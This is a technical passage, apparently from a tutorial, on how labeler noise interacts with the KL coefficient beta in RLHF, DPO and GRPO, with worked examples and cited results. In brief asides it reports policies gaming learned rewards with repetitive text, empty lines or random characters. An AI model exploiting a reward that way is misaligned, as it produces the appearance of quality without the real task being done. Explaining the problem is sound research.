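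The cancellation also requires noise to be averaged out before the reward reaches GRPO. Suppose a noisy judge scores every response afresh, and the better of two responses wins with probability σ(d/s). For groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting policy depends on β divided by the margin between the winning and losing probabilities. With d = 1, that margin is 0.46 at s = 1 and 0.24 at s = 2. At β = 0.5, starting from an even split, the better response ends up with 70% of the probability at s = 1 and 62% at s = 2.

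When an answer is either right or wrong, the division also evens out how far the policy moves on different prompts. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that, for large β, the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) is about q(1 − q)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) after dividing by the reference spread, where q is the reference policy's success rate. Without the division, the policy therefore moves about 13 times as far on a prompt with a 50% success rate as on one with a 2% success rate. Equalizing κ would instead make an extra nat yield the same true reward on every prompt.

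### The dispute over the division

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by the group's standard deviation creates a difficulty bias, giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They note that reinforcement learning often rescales advantages, but usually with one factor for the whole batch. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. It also removes a separate normalization by response length.

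Bay and Yearick calculate how much dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes the update when answers are scored right or wrong. If k of G answers are correct, the update points from the wrong answers toward the right ones. Its length is proportional to k(G − k)/G² without the division and to the square root of that with it. In groups of eight, the update for one correct answer is 44% as large as the update for an even split without the division, and 66% as large with it. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, prompts with extreme solve rates contribute 13.9% of the gradient without the division and 24.7% with it.

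Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as an adaptive step size. In their simplified model, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. Larger steps are therefore safe on prompts where the model nearly always succeeds or fails. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. By iteration 300, training accuracy with the division was about 3 percentage points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

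Other measurements suggest that the division often matters less than either side's theory implies. In the training run analyzed in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the average scaling factor was only 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. Prompts differed more in how often they contributed at all, since a group gives no update when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. The hardest prompts contributed on 2.14 steps per run and easy ones on 5.26. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% for two Dr. GRPO runs and 52.6% for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. Those runs used a 1-billion-parameter model and lasted only 80 steps.

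Liu, Chen and colleagues and Ge and colleagues all set β to zero, so their dispute is mostly about how efficiently the model learns. Without a KL penalty, multiplying one prompt's objective by a positive number does not change which response is best for that prompt. Dividing changes how fast the model learns each prompt and which prompts it fits best when it lacks the capacity to fit them all. With a KL penalty, dividing also changes the optimum, as the fixed-point condition shows. A good result at β = 0 is therefore weak evidence about whether to divide when training on a learned reward with a penalty.

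The division can also change where training ends if rewards depend on the other responses in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a bonus for diverse answers, for which the division moved the predicted fixed point by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

The division also cancels deliberate adjustments to the rewards. A developer who knew that one prompt's labels were noisy might multiply its rewards to compensate, but the group's standard deviation would grow by the same factor. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) encounters this problem with its own prompt-dependent scaling. It suggests either dropping the division or putting the adjustment into a separate β for each prompt.

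### Setting a KL budget

A developer can also set a limit of K nats on the policy's average KL divergence from the reference and maximize the expected learned reward within that limit. The limit then determines β.

The solution does not depend on s. Whether a policy meets the budget depends only on its probabilities, and its expected learned reward is its expected true reward divided by s, plus a constant shared by all policies. Changing s therefore changes neither which policies meet the budget nor how they rank.

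The closed-form policy is π_ref·exp(t·r̂)/Z, with t = 1/β. As t increases, the KL divergence grows at a rate of t times the variance of r̂ under the current policy. This rate is positive unless all responses have the same reward, so each attainable budget corresponds to exactly one β. If s doubles, the matching β halves and κ stays the same. In the earlier three-response example, a budget of 0.66 nats gives β = 0.5 for the labelers with s = 1 and β = 0.25 for those with s = 2.

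For small divergences, the KL is about half of t² times the variance of r̂, and the gain in learned reward is about t times that variance. Combining the two gives

gain in r̂ ≈ (reward spread of r̂) · √(2·KL).

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) mention in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that Bai and colleagues (2022) observed a linear relationship between reward and the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the labeler noise would halve the slope of that line without changing the best policy at any given KL divergence.

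Ziegler and colleagues used an adaptive controller to hit a KL target because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. After each step, the controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 times the result. β therefore rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so halving or doubling it takes about 35 updates.

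An adaptive KL controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), reward fell midway through training in a run with an adaptive controller and an initial β of 0.05, because the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward.

Stopping training at a given KL can have a similar effect to a KL budget. If each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·r̂(y)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the total to one, then after n steps the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(nη·r̂). This is the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/(nη). Doubling the noise then doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same policy. Real optimizers follow this path only roughly, so two runs stopped at the same KL can still differ.

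### What a budget costs

K has to be chosen for each task, because divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. Ten nats is 0.42 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but only 0.13 over a 75-token summary. K also stays the same when there is little to gain. If the responses to every prompt are almost equally good, a fixed β leaves the policy near the reference, whereas a controller lowers β until the policy has moved K nats.

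An average budget doesn't treat prompts equally either, because it implies one β for all of them, and noisier prompts still get less of the divergence. When divergences are small, a prompt with twice the noise and the same spread of true reward gets about a quarter as many nats. For the factual and legal questions in the previous section, an average budget of 0.355 nats gives the same split of 0.60 and 0.11. Giving every prompt its own equal budget would remove the effect of noise, but it would allow as much divergence on prompts where the choice hardly matters as on those where it matters a lot.

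### Changing the strength after training

Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues, changes the strength of the penalty without retraining. In the closed form, r̂/β equals log(π_β/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Multiplying the reward by λ, or equivalently dividing β by λ, therefore gives

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π_β(y)/π_ref(y)]^λ.

Setting λ to 0 gives the reference policy, 1 gives the tuned policy, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the tuned policy. If a developer trained on labels with s = 2 and later learned that s = 1 was the right comparison, λ = 2 would undo the difference. A developer who doesn't know the right s can still try several values of λ and judge the resulting text.

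Applying the formula to whole responses would require summing over all possible texts, so the method approximates it by mixing the two models' scores for each next token, with weights λ and 1 − λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries, using a model trained at β = 0.1 and values of λ from 0.5 to 10. A larger language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures performed much like models retrained at the corresponding β, and both showed that β = 0.1 was too restrictive.

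Large values of λ can damage the text. In another experiment, the model had to rewrite arguments as natural prose without adding claims. Raising λ to 2 reduced invented content, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. The method also doubles the time and memory of generation, so Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also adjusts the strength by a factor λ, either during training or when generating text.

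### Published settings

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For continuing stories, they used the adaptive controller with KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. Because they had rescaled the reward, each additional nat of KL had to raise it by 0.1 or 0.03 of a standard deviation to offset the penalty.

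*Learning to summarize from human feedback* combined the mean shift with a KL penalty measured from a supervised model, so its choice of β still depended on labeler noise. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The best coefficients can be compared directly with the stronger-looking ones from 2019 only if both rewards are in the same unit.

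Smaller projects have often relied on rules of thumb. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over initial KL coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 with an adaptive controller. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats because these tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), the policy at first earned high rewards with empty lines and random characters. Adding a normalization step made training much more stable, though progress was slow.

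Many recent projects train on mathematics or code, where a program checks the answer, and some of them drop the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward, stays accurate when the policy moves away from the reference. Setting β to zero also saves the memory and computation that the reference model requires. Ge and colleagues also drop the penalty, citing two 2025 studies in which removing it made training faster and improved results. *FG-ExPO*, by contrast, keeps the penalty and varies its coefficient during training.

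When β is zero, κ is zero at any noise level, but the reason for dropping the KL penalty does not apply to learned rewards. Lambert treats preference tuning and training on checkable answers as separate stages, and describes preference data as noisier and its rewards as proxies for the real objective.

The noise scale matters again, even with no KL penalty, when a developer adds the two kinds of reward, as in the earlier example of a learned correction added to a handwritten reward. Dividing the combined reward by its standard deviation would not fix this, because the division leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged.

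## Carrying beta from one dataset to another

A developer who has found a good β on one dataset will often want to reuse it on another. Suppose the two datasets share the true reward r∗, the reference policy and the training recipe, but the labelers' noise scale is s₁ in the old dataset and s₂ in the new one. The tuned policy depends on κ = βs, so the developer should keep that product constant:

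**β₂ = β₁ · s₁/s₂.**

If the new labelers are twice as noisy, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.05. The rule needs only the ratio of the noise scales.

If the two groups of labelers want different things, no β will make the policies match. If the new project starts from a different reference policy, keeping κ constant preserves how much true reward offsets one nat of KL divergence, but the tuned policy will still be different. The training recipe matters because β also multiplies the gradient in DPO, so a run that stops well short of its optimum may not respond to β as the rule predicts.

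### What agreement rates leave out

Developers rarely know s₁/s₂, but they often have labeler agreement rates. Suppose two independent labelers agree on 63% of pairs in one dataset and on 73% in another. If each labeler picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When all pairs in a dataset have the same true gap, agreement of 63% implies p = 0.755 and agreement of 73% implies p = 0.839. The log-odds are 1.13 and 1.65, a ratio of 1.47.

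If labelers in the 63% dataset are 1.47 times as noisy as those in the 73% dataset, a developer moving from the 73% dataset to the 63% one should lower β from 0.1 to 0.068. But the labelers may be equally careful in both datasets, and the responses in the 63% dataset may be closer in quality. In that case β should stay at 0.1, because the tuned policy should separate those responses less.

An experiment on color perception shows how much the choice of pairs can affect a labeler's error rate. In *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, one person at one computer repeatedly clicked the redder of two boxes. When the difference in red ranged from 0 to 60 on a 255-point scale, the person was wrong 9% of the time. When both colors came from a set that the person tended to confuse, the reported error rate was 50%. The labeler and the task were the same,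 so the closeness of the colors probably explains the higher error rate.

Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so even the calculation of p is unreliable. Agreement of 63% could also arise if everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest.

Published agreement rates are even harder to compare, because they cover different combinations of labelers and researchers. The 63% figure for HH-RLHF is agreement between labelers and researchers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If researchers pick the better response on 90% of equal-gap pairs, 63% agreement implies that labelers pick it on only 66%, not 75.5%.

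Agreement also varies a lot within a single dataset. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, and sorted the pairs by the reward gap that a reward model assigned them. GPT-4's choices matched the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Part of this pattern is circular, because the reward model was trained on the same labels and a wrong label tends to shrink the gap on its pair. The pattern also doesn't show that the labelers became careless when the responses were close.

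### How choice modelers compare noise

Consumer choice researchers met this problem decades ago. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993), Swait and Louviere explained that two datasets can give weights of different sizes even when tastes are identical, because each estimated weight is the taste weight divided by the noise scale.

If two datasets differ only in noise, all the weights differ by the same factor. Suppose people's actual trips give weights of −0.4 on cost and −0.2 on travel time, and their answers to a survey give −0.6 and −0.3. Both survey weights are 1.5 times as large, so the same tastes with two thirds of the noise would explain the difference. If the survey weights were −0.6 and −0.1, a difference in noise alone could not explain them, because the two weights would differ by different factors.

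Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, credit Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) with an efficient way to estimate this factor. The researcher sets the noise scale to 1 in one dataset by convention, multiplies all the shared weights by a factor μ in the other, and chooses the weights and μ that maximize the combined likelihood of both datasets. Bradley and Daly say that the datasets must have at least two weights in common. With only one, some value of μ would always make the two estimates match exactly, so the researcher could not test the assumption of shared tastes.

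In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method to 255 actual choices between train, bus and car and 434 choices in hypothetical scenarios. Their estimate of μ was 1.33, which would mean the hypothetical choices were less noisy, but it was not significantly different from 1.

Shared preferences are also an assumption that researchers can test. They fit a restricted model, in which the datasets share weights but differ in noise, and an unrestricted one, in which each dataset has its own weights. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* gives the test statistic as

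LR = −2 · (LL_R − LL_U),

where LL_R and LL_U are the log-likelihoods of the restricted and unrestricted models. If preferences are shared, LR follows a chi-squared distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the unrestricted model.

Morikawa and colleagues report log-likelihoods of −427.59 for the joint model and −420.43 for the two separate models combined, which use three more parameters. LR is therefore 14.3, and a value this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the trade-offs were the same. The test rejects somewhat too often here because some people answered several hypothetical questions. But the separate models also give very different values for an hour of a business traveler's time, about 1,500 yen from actual trips and 400 from hypothetical ones. Differences in noise cannot explain this gap, since the noise scale cancels when one weight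 is divided by another.

When the test fails, the relative noise is not meaningful. *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* compared preferences in South Africa and Zimbabwe and rejected the assumption that they were the same. The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in noise, and they modeled the countries separately.

### Estimating the multiplier for beta

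The same method works with reward models. A developer fits one reward model to each dataset and scores the same pairs of responses with both. The pairs need no labels, but both reward models should be accurate on them. Sampling the pairs from the reference policy is sensible if both datasets contain similar responses.

As with the two groups of labelers compared earlier, if data were unlimited, plotting the new model's gaps against the old model's would give a line through the origin with slope s₁/s₂. The developer should multiply β by this slope. Each model should first be calibrated on held-out labels from its own dataset, so that differences in training do not change the slope.

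Errors in the old model's gaps bias the slope of an ordinary regression toward zero. Suppose the correct slope is 0.5 and the old gaps have a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from real differences and 1 from estimation error. The fitted slope will then be 0.375, and the developer will lower β from 0.1 to 0.0375 instead of 0.05. Regressing the old gaps on the new ones and inverting the slope biases the estimate upward. If a quarter of the new gaps' variance is also error, the estimate will be 0.67.

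One correction is to split the old dataset in half and fit a reward model to each half. The two models' errors from label noise are independent, so the covariance between their gaps measures only the real variance, here 3. The covariance between the new model's gaps and either old model's gaps is 1.5, and dividing 1.5 by 3 recovers the slope of 0.5. Splitting the data doesn't remove errors that the models share, such as a bias toward long answers inherited from the same base model.

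Morikawa and colleagues describe a sequential method that suggests a shortcut. They fit a model to the hypothetical choices, used it to score the options in the actual trips, and let a single coefficient rescale those scores. A developer could likewise take the old reward model's gap g on each newly labeled pair and fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b · g).

The coefficient b estimates s₁/s₂ without a second reward model. The procedure is the earlier calibration, applied to a different group's labels. If the old gaps have a standard deviation of about 1.7 and b is 0.5, a thousand labels give a standard error of roughly 0.05. Errors in g still bias b toward zero, so the developer needs to correct for them here too.

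Before multiplying β by the slope, the developer should check that a single slope fits the data. A simple check is to add another feature, such as the difference in length between the responses, so that the log-odds become b·g + c·(length difference). If the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 3.84, the extra term is significant at the 5% level. This may be because the new labelers value length differently, or because the old reward model misjudged how much its own labelers valued it. With 60,000 labels, even a trivial effect will be significant, so the size of c matters more than the test result. The developer can also estimate the slope separately by topic. A slope of 0.5 on factual questions and 1.2 on creative writing would mean that no single β carries over.

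In a study by Bradley and Daly, noise explained much but not all of the difference between groups of choices. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine possible services in each of three experiments. Choices further down the ranking were much noisier, and allowing for this greatly improved the fit. Also letting the weights differ by rank improved it by another 108 to 180 log-likelihood units, with 30 to 42 more parameters. To rule out an artifact, they simulated rankings with constant noise, and neither effect appeared.

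### Sweeps of beta on different data

Several projects have trained models at many values of β, and the best value often changes with the data. This supports retuning β for each dataset, but it supports the rescaling rule only if labeler noise causes the change.

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia language models on two versions of HH-RLHF. They kept the original pairs in the "low gap" version and replaced each rejected response with one generated by a fine-tuned Pythia model in the "high gap" version. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, while a larger β helped on the high-gap pairs.

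A larger true gap would not by itself call for a larger β. But no labeler compared the high-gap pairs. The winner is always the response that a human preferred in the original pair, so the labels are perfectly consistent by construction, and the rule gives a larger β when there is less noise. The result fits the rule, but it does not isolate the effect of noise. The rejected responses all come from one small model, so a policy can learn to recognize that model's style, and their length may differ too. Because Δ is a sum over tokens, a policy can reach the same target with smaller changes per token when responses are long. An average change of 0.01 nats per token adds 1 to Δ over 100 tokens and 5 over 500.

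Wu and colleagues then varied β during training. Their method raises β on batches where the policy's estimate of the reward gap is above its running average, and drops a fifth of the pairs, tending to keep those with typical gaps. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the two changes together raised the win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%, while filtering alone raised it to 53.4% and varying β alone to 55.2%. An estimated gap can be large because the true gap is large or because the labels are consistent, and the method raises β in both cases, whereas the rule would raise it only for consistent labels.

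Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) controlled more of the training recipe in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on Dolci-Instruct-DPO and on UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned model at each size. They tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and β on both datasets, with β at 0.01, 0.02 or 0.04. For each size, they then took the best combination for Dolci and measured its regret on UltraFeedback. Regret is 0 for the best of the nine combinations and 1 for the worst.

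| Model size (billions of parameters) | Regret on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. The reference model and the evaluation were the same, so the difference must come from the preference data or from chance variation between runs, which a single seed per setting cannot rule out. But everything about the data changed at once, including the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels. The Dolci runs were also roughly four times as long, since about 30% of training was 600 updates on Dolci and 144 on UltraFeedback. The best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest tested, which might be because shorter runs need a higher rate regardless of label noise. The best β on Dolci was the lowest tested at every model size, so the true optimum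 may be lower still.

*Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* reports a Hugging Face sweep over a much wider range of β, from 0.01 to 0.9, at a fixed learning rate. The sweep paired one model with UltraFeedback and another with OpenOrca, so a difference between the two best values could be due to the model rather than the data. Hugging Face added 0.01 to the range after finding that such a small value sometimes worked well.

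Changing only the model can change the best β. *Linear-DPO* (2026) tuned image generators on subsets of the same dataset, and the best β was 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for the larger SDXL. These values are far larger than those for language models because the loss has a different unit. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched β from 0.01 to 0.1 for a Llama model, but from 0.03 to 0.3 for a Mistral and an OLMo model.

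Some sweeps show little difference between β values. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), a β of 0.05 gave the lowest perplexity on nursing notes, at 13.98, but 0.1 gave 14.12 and 0.01 gave 14.20, with a reported spread of nearly 3 around each figure. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to detect paraphrases, using preference pairs that always ranked the correct label above the incorrect one. A β of 0.2 did best, also by a modest margin. Because these preferences came from an answer key, the result is weak evidence of which β would suit human comparisons.

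None of these sweeps varied noise alone. An experiment that did would keep the prompts and responses fixed, generate many labels per pair from one reward model at s = 1 and again at s = 2, and sweep β on each set. If training gets close to its optimum, the best β should be half as large at s = 2. A developer could run this experiment on a small model before relying on the rule for a large one.

### Human and AI labels in one training set

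Many developers combine human labels with labels from an AI judge. If both sources share r∗ but the noise scale is 1 for the human labels and 0.5 for the AI labels, a single β restrains the policy half as much on AI-labeled prompts as on human-labeled ones. The same happened with the easier prompts in the earlier example.

The developer can correct for the difference in noise by adapting Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's joint method, fitting one reward model to both sources and multiplying its reward gaps by μ whenever the label comes from the AI. Here μ would be 2, the human noise scale divided by the AI's, and the learned reward would be in units of human noise. In DPO, the equivalent is β = 0.1 on the human pairs and 0.2 on the AI pairs, so that the same true gap gives the same target Δ for both sources. The developer should choose μ on held-out labels, because a network that memorizes one source's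 labels will make that source look less noisy than it is.

Ignoring a difference in noise can also distort the relative weights the model learns. In one of the Stockholm experiments, Bradley and Daly first fitted all the rankings with a single noise scale and estimated that commuters valued a bus that was clean inside and out 0.66 times as much as avoiding a 20% fare increase. When they let the noise differ by rank, the estimate rose to 1.36 times as much. In preference training, the balance between accuracy and tone could shift in the same way.

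For AI labels, the assumption of a shared r∗ is the weak point. An AI judge with a bias toward long answers will apply it consistently, so its labels will look precise instead of noisy. A developer who corrected only for noise would give this bias more weight.

Morikawa and colleagues had a similar worry that hypothetical choices can differ systematically from real ones. They gave the hypothetical data some separate terms, shared only the trade-offs, and left out the survey-bias terms when forecasting. A developer could likewise model the AI's log-odds as μ·(reward gap) + c·(length difference) and train the policy on the reward alone. The human labels would then determine how much length is really worth, if there are enough of them and the responses vary in length.

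Wu and colleagues also mixed two kinds of data, though without AI labels. They added high-gap pairs to the original HH-RLHF pairs in different proportions. With ordinary DPO, the win rate was about 50% when high-gap pairs made up 10% or 20% of the data, but 29% when they made up 40%. In the 40% mixture, adjusting β for each batch raised the win rate only to 35%, and adjusting it for each pair lowered it to 17%. These results show that a β which works for one mixture can fail when the proportions change. They are not a fair test of a correction with one multiplier per source, because the two kinds of pairs differed in more than label noise.

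### Comparing runs at equal KL

Even a carefully estimated slope gives only a starting point for β, so the developer still has to compare trained models. Comparing their final win rates can mislead, because β and the learning rate both affect how far a model moves. In *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026), a model proposed changes to molecules, and both settings mostly controlled the same trade-off between improving the target properties and staying similar to the original molecules. Raising the learning rate improved the properties but reduced similarity, while raising β increased similarity but gave less improvement in the properties.

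Suppose one run wins 54% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 30 nats from the reference, and another wins 51% at 12 nats. If an earlier checkpoint of the first run also won 51% at 12 nats, the first run scored higher because it moved further from the reference, rather than because its settings produced more quality for the same divergence. The second run might also have reached 54% with a smaller β.

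A search could therefore start from the old β multiplied by the estimated slope, or from the old β unchanged if a single slope does not fit. The developer then tries values a factor of two apart on either side, each with several learning rates, since Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching the two together. For every run, the developer saves checkpoints and samples responses from each to a fixed set of prompts. The average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over a checkpoint's responses estimates its KL divergence from the reference model.

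Independent judges score the same responses, and the developer plots quality against KL for each run. If one curve lies above another at the same KL, its settings are better. Settings whose curves coincide differ only in how far they move the model from the reference model, so the developer only has to choose a point on the curve. If the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the developer needs to extend the range.

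Validation loss is a poor way to choose a setting. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest loss at each model size, its regret on chat benchmarks averaged 0.62. They recommend using several chat benchmarks, which they found more consistent with one another than tests of separate skills, and checking the other tests for drops in performance. Short runs can help rule out settings. The ranking after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Early checkpoints have usually moved less from the reference model, so it helps to compare them at equal KL here too.

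A developer can also check the slope by measuring KL. If the rescaling was right, the model trained on the new dataset should end about as far from the reference as the old model did on the same prompts. If it has moved twice as far, the slope was probably too small, the labelers want different things, or one of the runs stopped early. A developer who trusts the shared reward but not the slope can instead aim for the old model's KL, since a KL target does not depend on labeler noise.

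## Data that can separate noise from reward

Estimating relative noise from comparisons requires assuming that the two groups of labelers share a reward. Other kinds of data each require their own assumption, but they can weaken this one or supply a unit for the reward, so that the noise scale s can be measured instead of set by convention.

### Repeated labels and test questions

Repeated labels on the same pair measure the probability of each choice directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from similar pairs. If 75 of 100 people prefer A to B, the estimated rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With repeated labels on every pair among three responses, the developer can also check whether the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. But these rates still give only the reward gap divided by the noise scale s, not the two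 separately.

Having several labelers judge the same pairs can show which labelers are noisier, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose labelers i and j pick the better response with probabilities p_i and p_j, and their errors are independent. If a_ij is the rate at which they agree, then

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1).

Three labelers are enough to estimate each one's accuracy from how often each two of them agree, whereas two labelers give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply that the three are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, assuming each does better than chance. The log-odds are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.85, so the third labeler is about 2.6 times as noisy as the first. This assumes that all the response pairs have the same reward gap. If some pairs are closer than others, labelers tend to err on the same ones, so their errors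 are not independent. A shared preference for long answers has a similar effect, because labelers who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Test questions with known answers avoid this problem, since the developer can score each labeler separately. The developer still has to account for differences in difficulty. Suppose half the test questions have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 4. A labeler with s = 1 gets 86% right and one with s = 2 gets 75% right. The ratio of their log-odds of a correct answer is 1.6, although the second labeler is twice as noisy. Comparing labelers separately on easy and hard questions would fix this. Labelers may also take more care over questions they recognize as tests.

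A developer can also set the unit of reward by inserting one factual error into a correct answer and defining the reward gap between the two versions as 1. If labelers prefer the correct version 90% of the time, s is 1/2.197, or 0.46 errors. Under the same model, they should prefer the correct version over one with two such errors 98.8% of the time, which the developer can check. The unit is useful only if such errors matter about equally and labelers are as noisy on ordinary pairs as on these.

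### What response times add

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this to recover preferences without assuming a particular error distribution.

Let v be the gap that a labeler perceives on one occasion, which is the true gap plus an error that averages zero. The labeler picks A if v is positive and B if it is negative. Suppose that a larger perceived gap, in either direction, always means a faster answer. The labelers who pick A within t seconds are then those with v above some value k, and those who pick B within t seconds are those with v below −k. If, at every t, at least as many people have picked A as B, then P(v > k) is at least P(v < −k) for every k. The average of v is

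∫ [P(v > k) − P(v < −k)] dk,

with k running from zero to infinity, so it cannot be negative. A is therefore at least as good as B.

A majority choosing A does not establish that people perceive A as better on average. If 60% of people perceive A as better by 1 and 40% perceive B as better by 3, most people pick A, but the average gap favors B by 0.6. Response times would reveal the problem, because the fast answers would all be for B.

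The argument gives the direction of the true gap. Measuring its size requires a model of how time depends on it. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence builds up at an average rate d, here the reward gap, with random fluctuations along the way. The labeler decides when the evidence for one response reaches a threshold h. If the labeler picks the better response with probability p and takes T seconds on average to decide, then

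**d = h · (2p − 1)/T.**

Suppose labelers pick the better response 75% of the time on two prompts, but take 2 seconds on the first and 4 seconds on the second. The reward gap, now measured in units of the labeler's threshold h, is 0.25h on the first prompt and 0.125h on the second. Since the choice rates are equal, the noise scale and κ are also twice as large on the first prompt. Comparisons alone could not distinguish the two prompts.

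This depends on the threshold staying the same. A labeler in a hurry may settle for half as much evidence. On a pair with 75% accuracy, that lowers accuracy to 63% and cuts the decision time by 73%. The gap is the same and the noise has doubled, but a developer who assumed that the threshold had not changed would conclude that the gap had doubled and the noise had quadrupled. Recorded times also include reading, which has little to do with the strength of a preference.

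### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times, without a formula for them. It first divides the comparisons into groups within which a faster answer should mean a stronger preference, such as comparisons by the same person. It then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry at the bottom.

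Each comparison's score is the learned reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the dummy's score is always zero. Training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model fills each place in turn, choosing among the remaining entries with probability proportional to exp(score). If a group contains two comparisons with scores of 2 and 1, the probability of the correct ranking is

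e²/(e² + e + 1) · e/(e + 1) = 0.665 · 0.731 = 0.49.

A group with a single comparison and a score of d gives e^d/(e^d + 1), which is σ(d), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have response times with comparisons that don't.

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the method identifies the strength of each preference exactly. The score for A over B must be the negative of the score for B over A. This rules out adding a constant to all the scores, but not changing their unit. Plackett–Luce, like Bradley–Terry, assumes errors of a standard size, so the scores are in units of those errors. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves cite a classical result that rankings of differences determine utility only up to a linear transformation.

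Switching to this loss can also change the size of the learned reward. Suppose every comparison has a true gap of 1 and s is 1, so the order of response times within a group is random. Ordinary training learns a gap of 1. Training on ranked groups of two learns a gap of about 0.63, because the loss also fits this random order as well as the choices. At the same β, κ would be 1.6 times as large. A developer who adopts the method should therefore retune β, even if the labels are the same.

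The experiments show that the order of strength can help a reward model learn. In simulations with 50 training comparisons, Kaufmann and colleagues gave different groups different response speeds and measured the correlation between true and learned gap sizes. When choices followed Bradley–Terry, the correlation was 0.68 with the new method and 0.53 with ordinary training. When choices and times came from a drift-diffusion model, it was 0.56 with the new method and 0.50 with ordinary training. Ranking fast and slow groups together lowered the new method's Bradley–Terry correlation to 0.38. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a reward model whose gaps were all ten times too large would score the same.

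Human response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref and tested it on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% |
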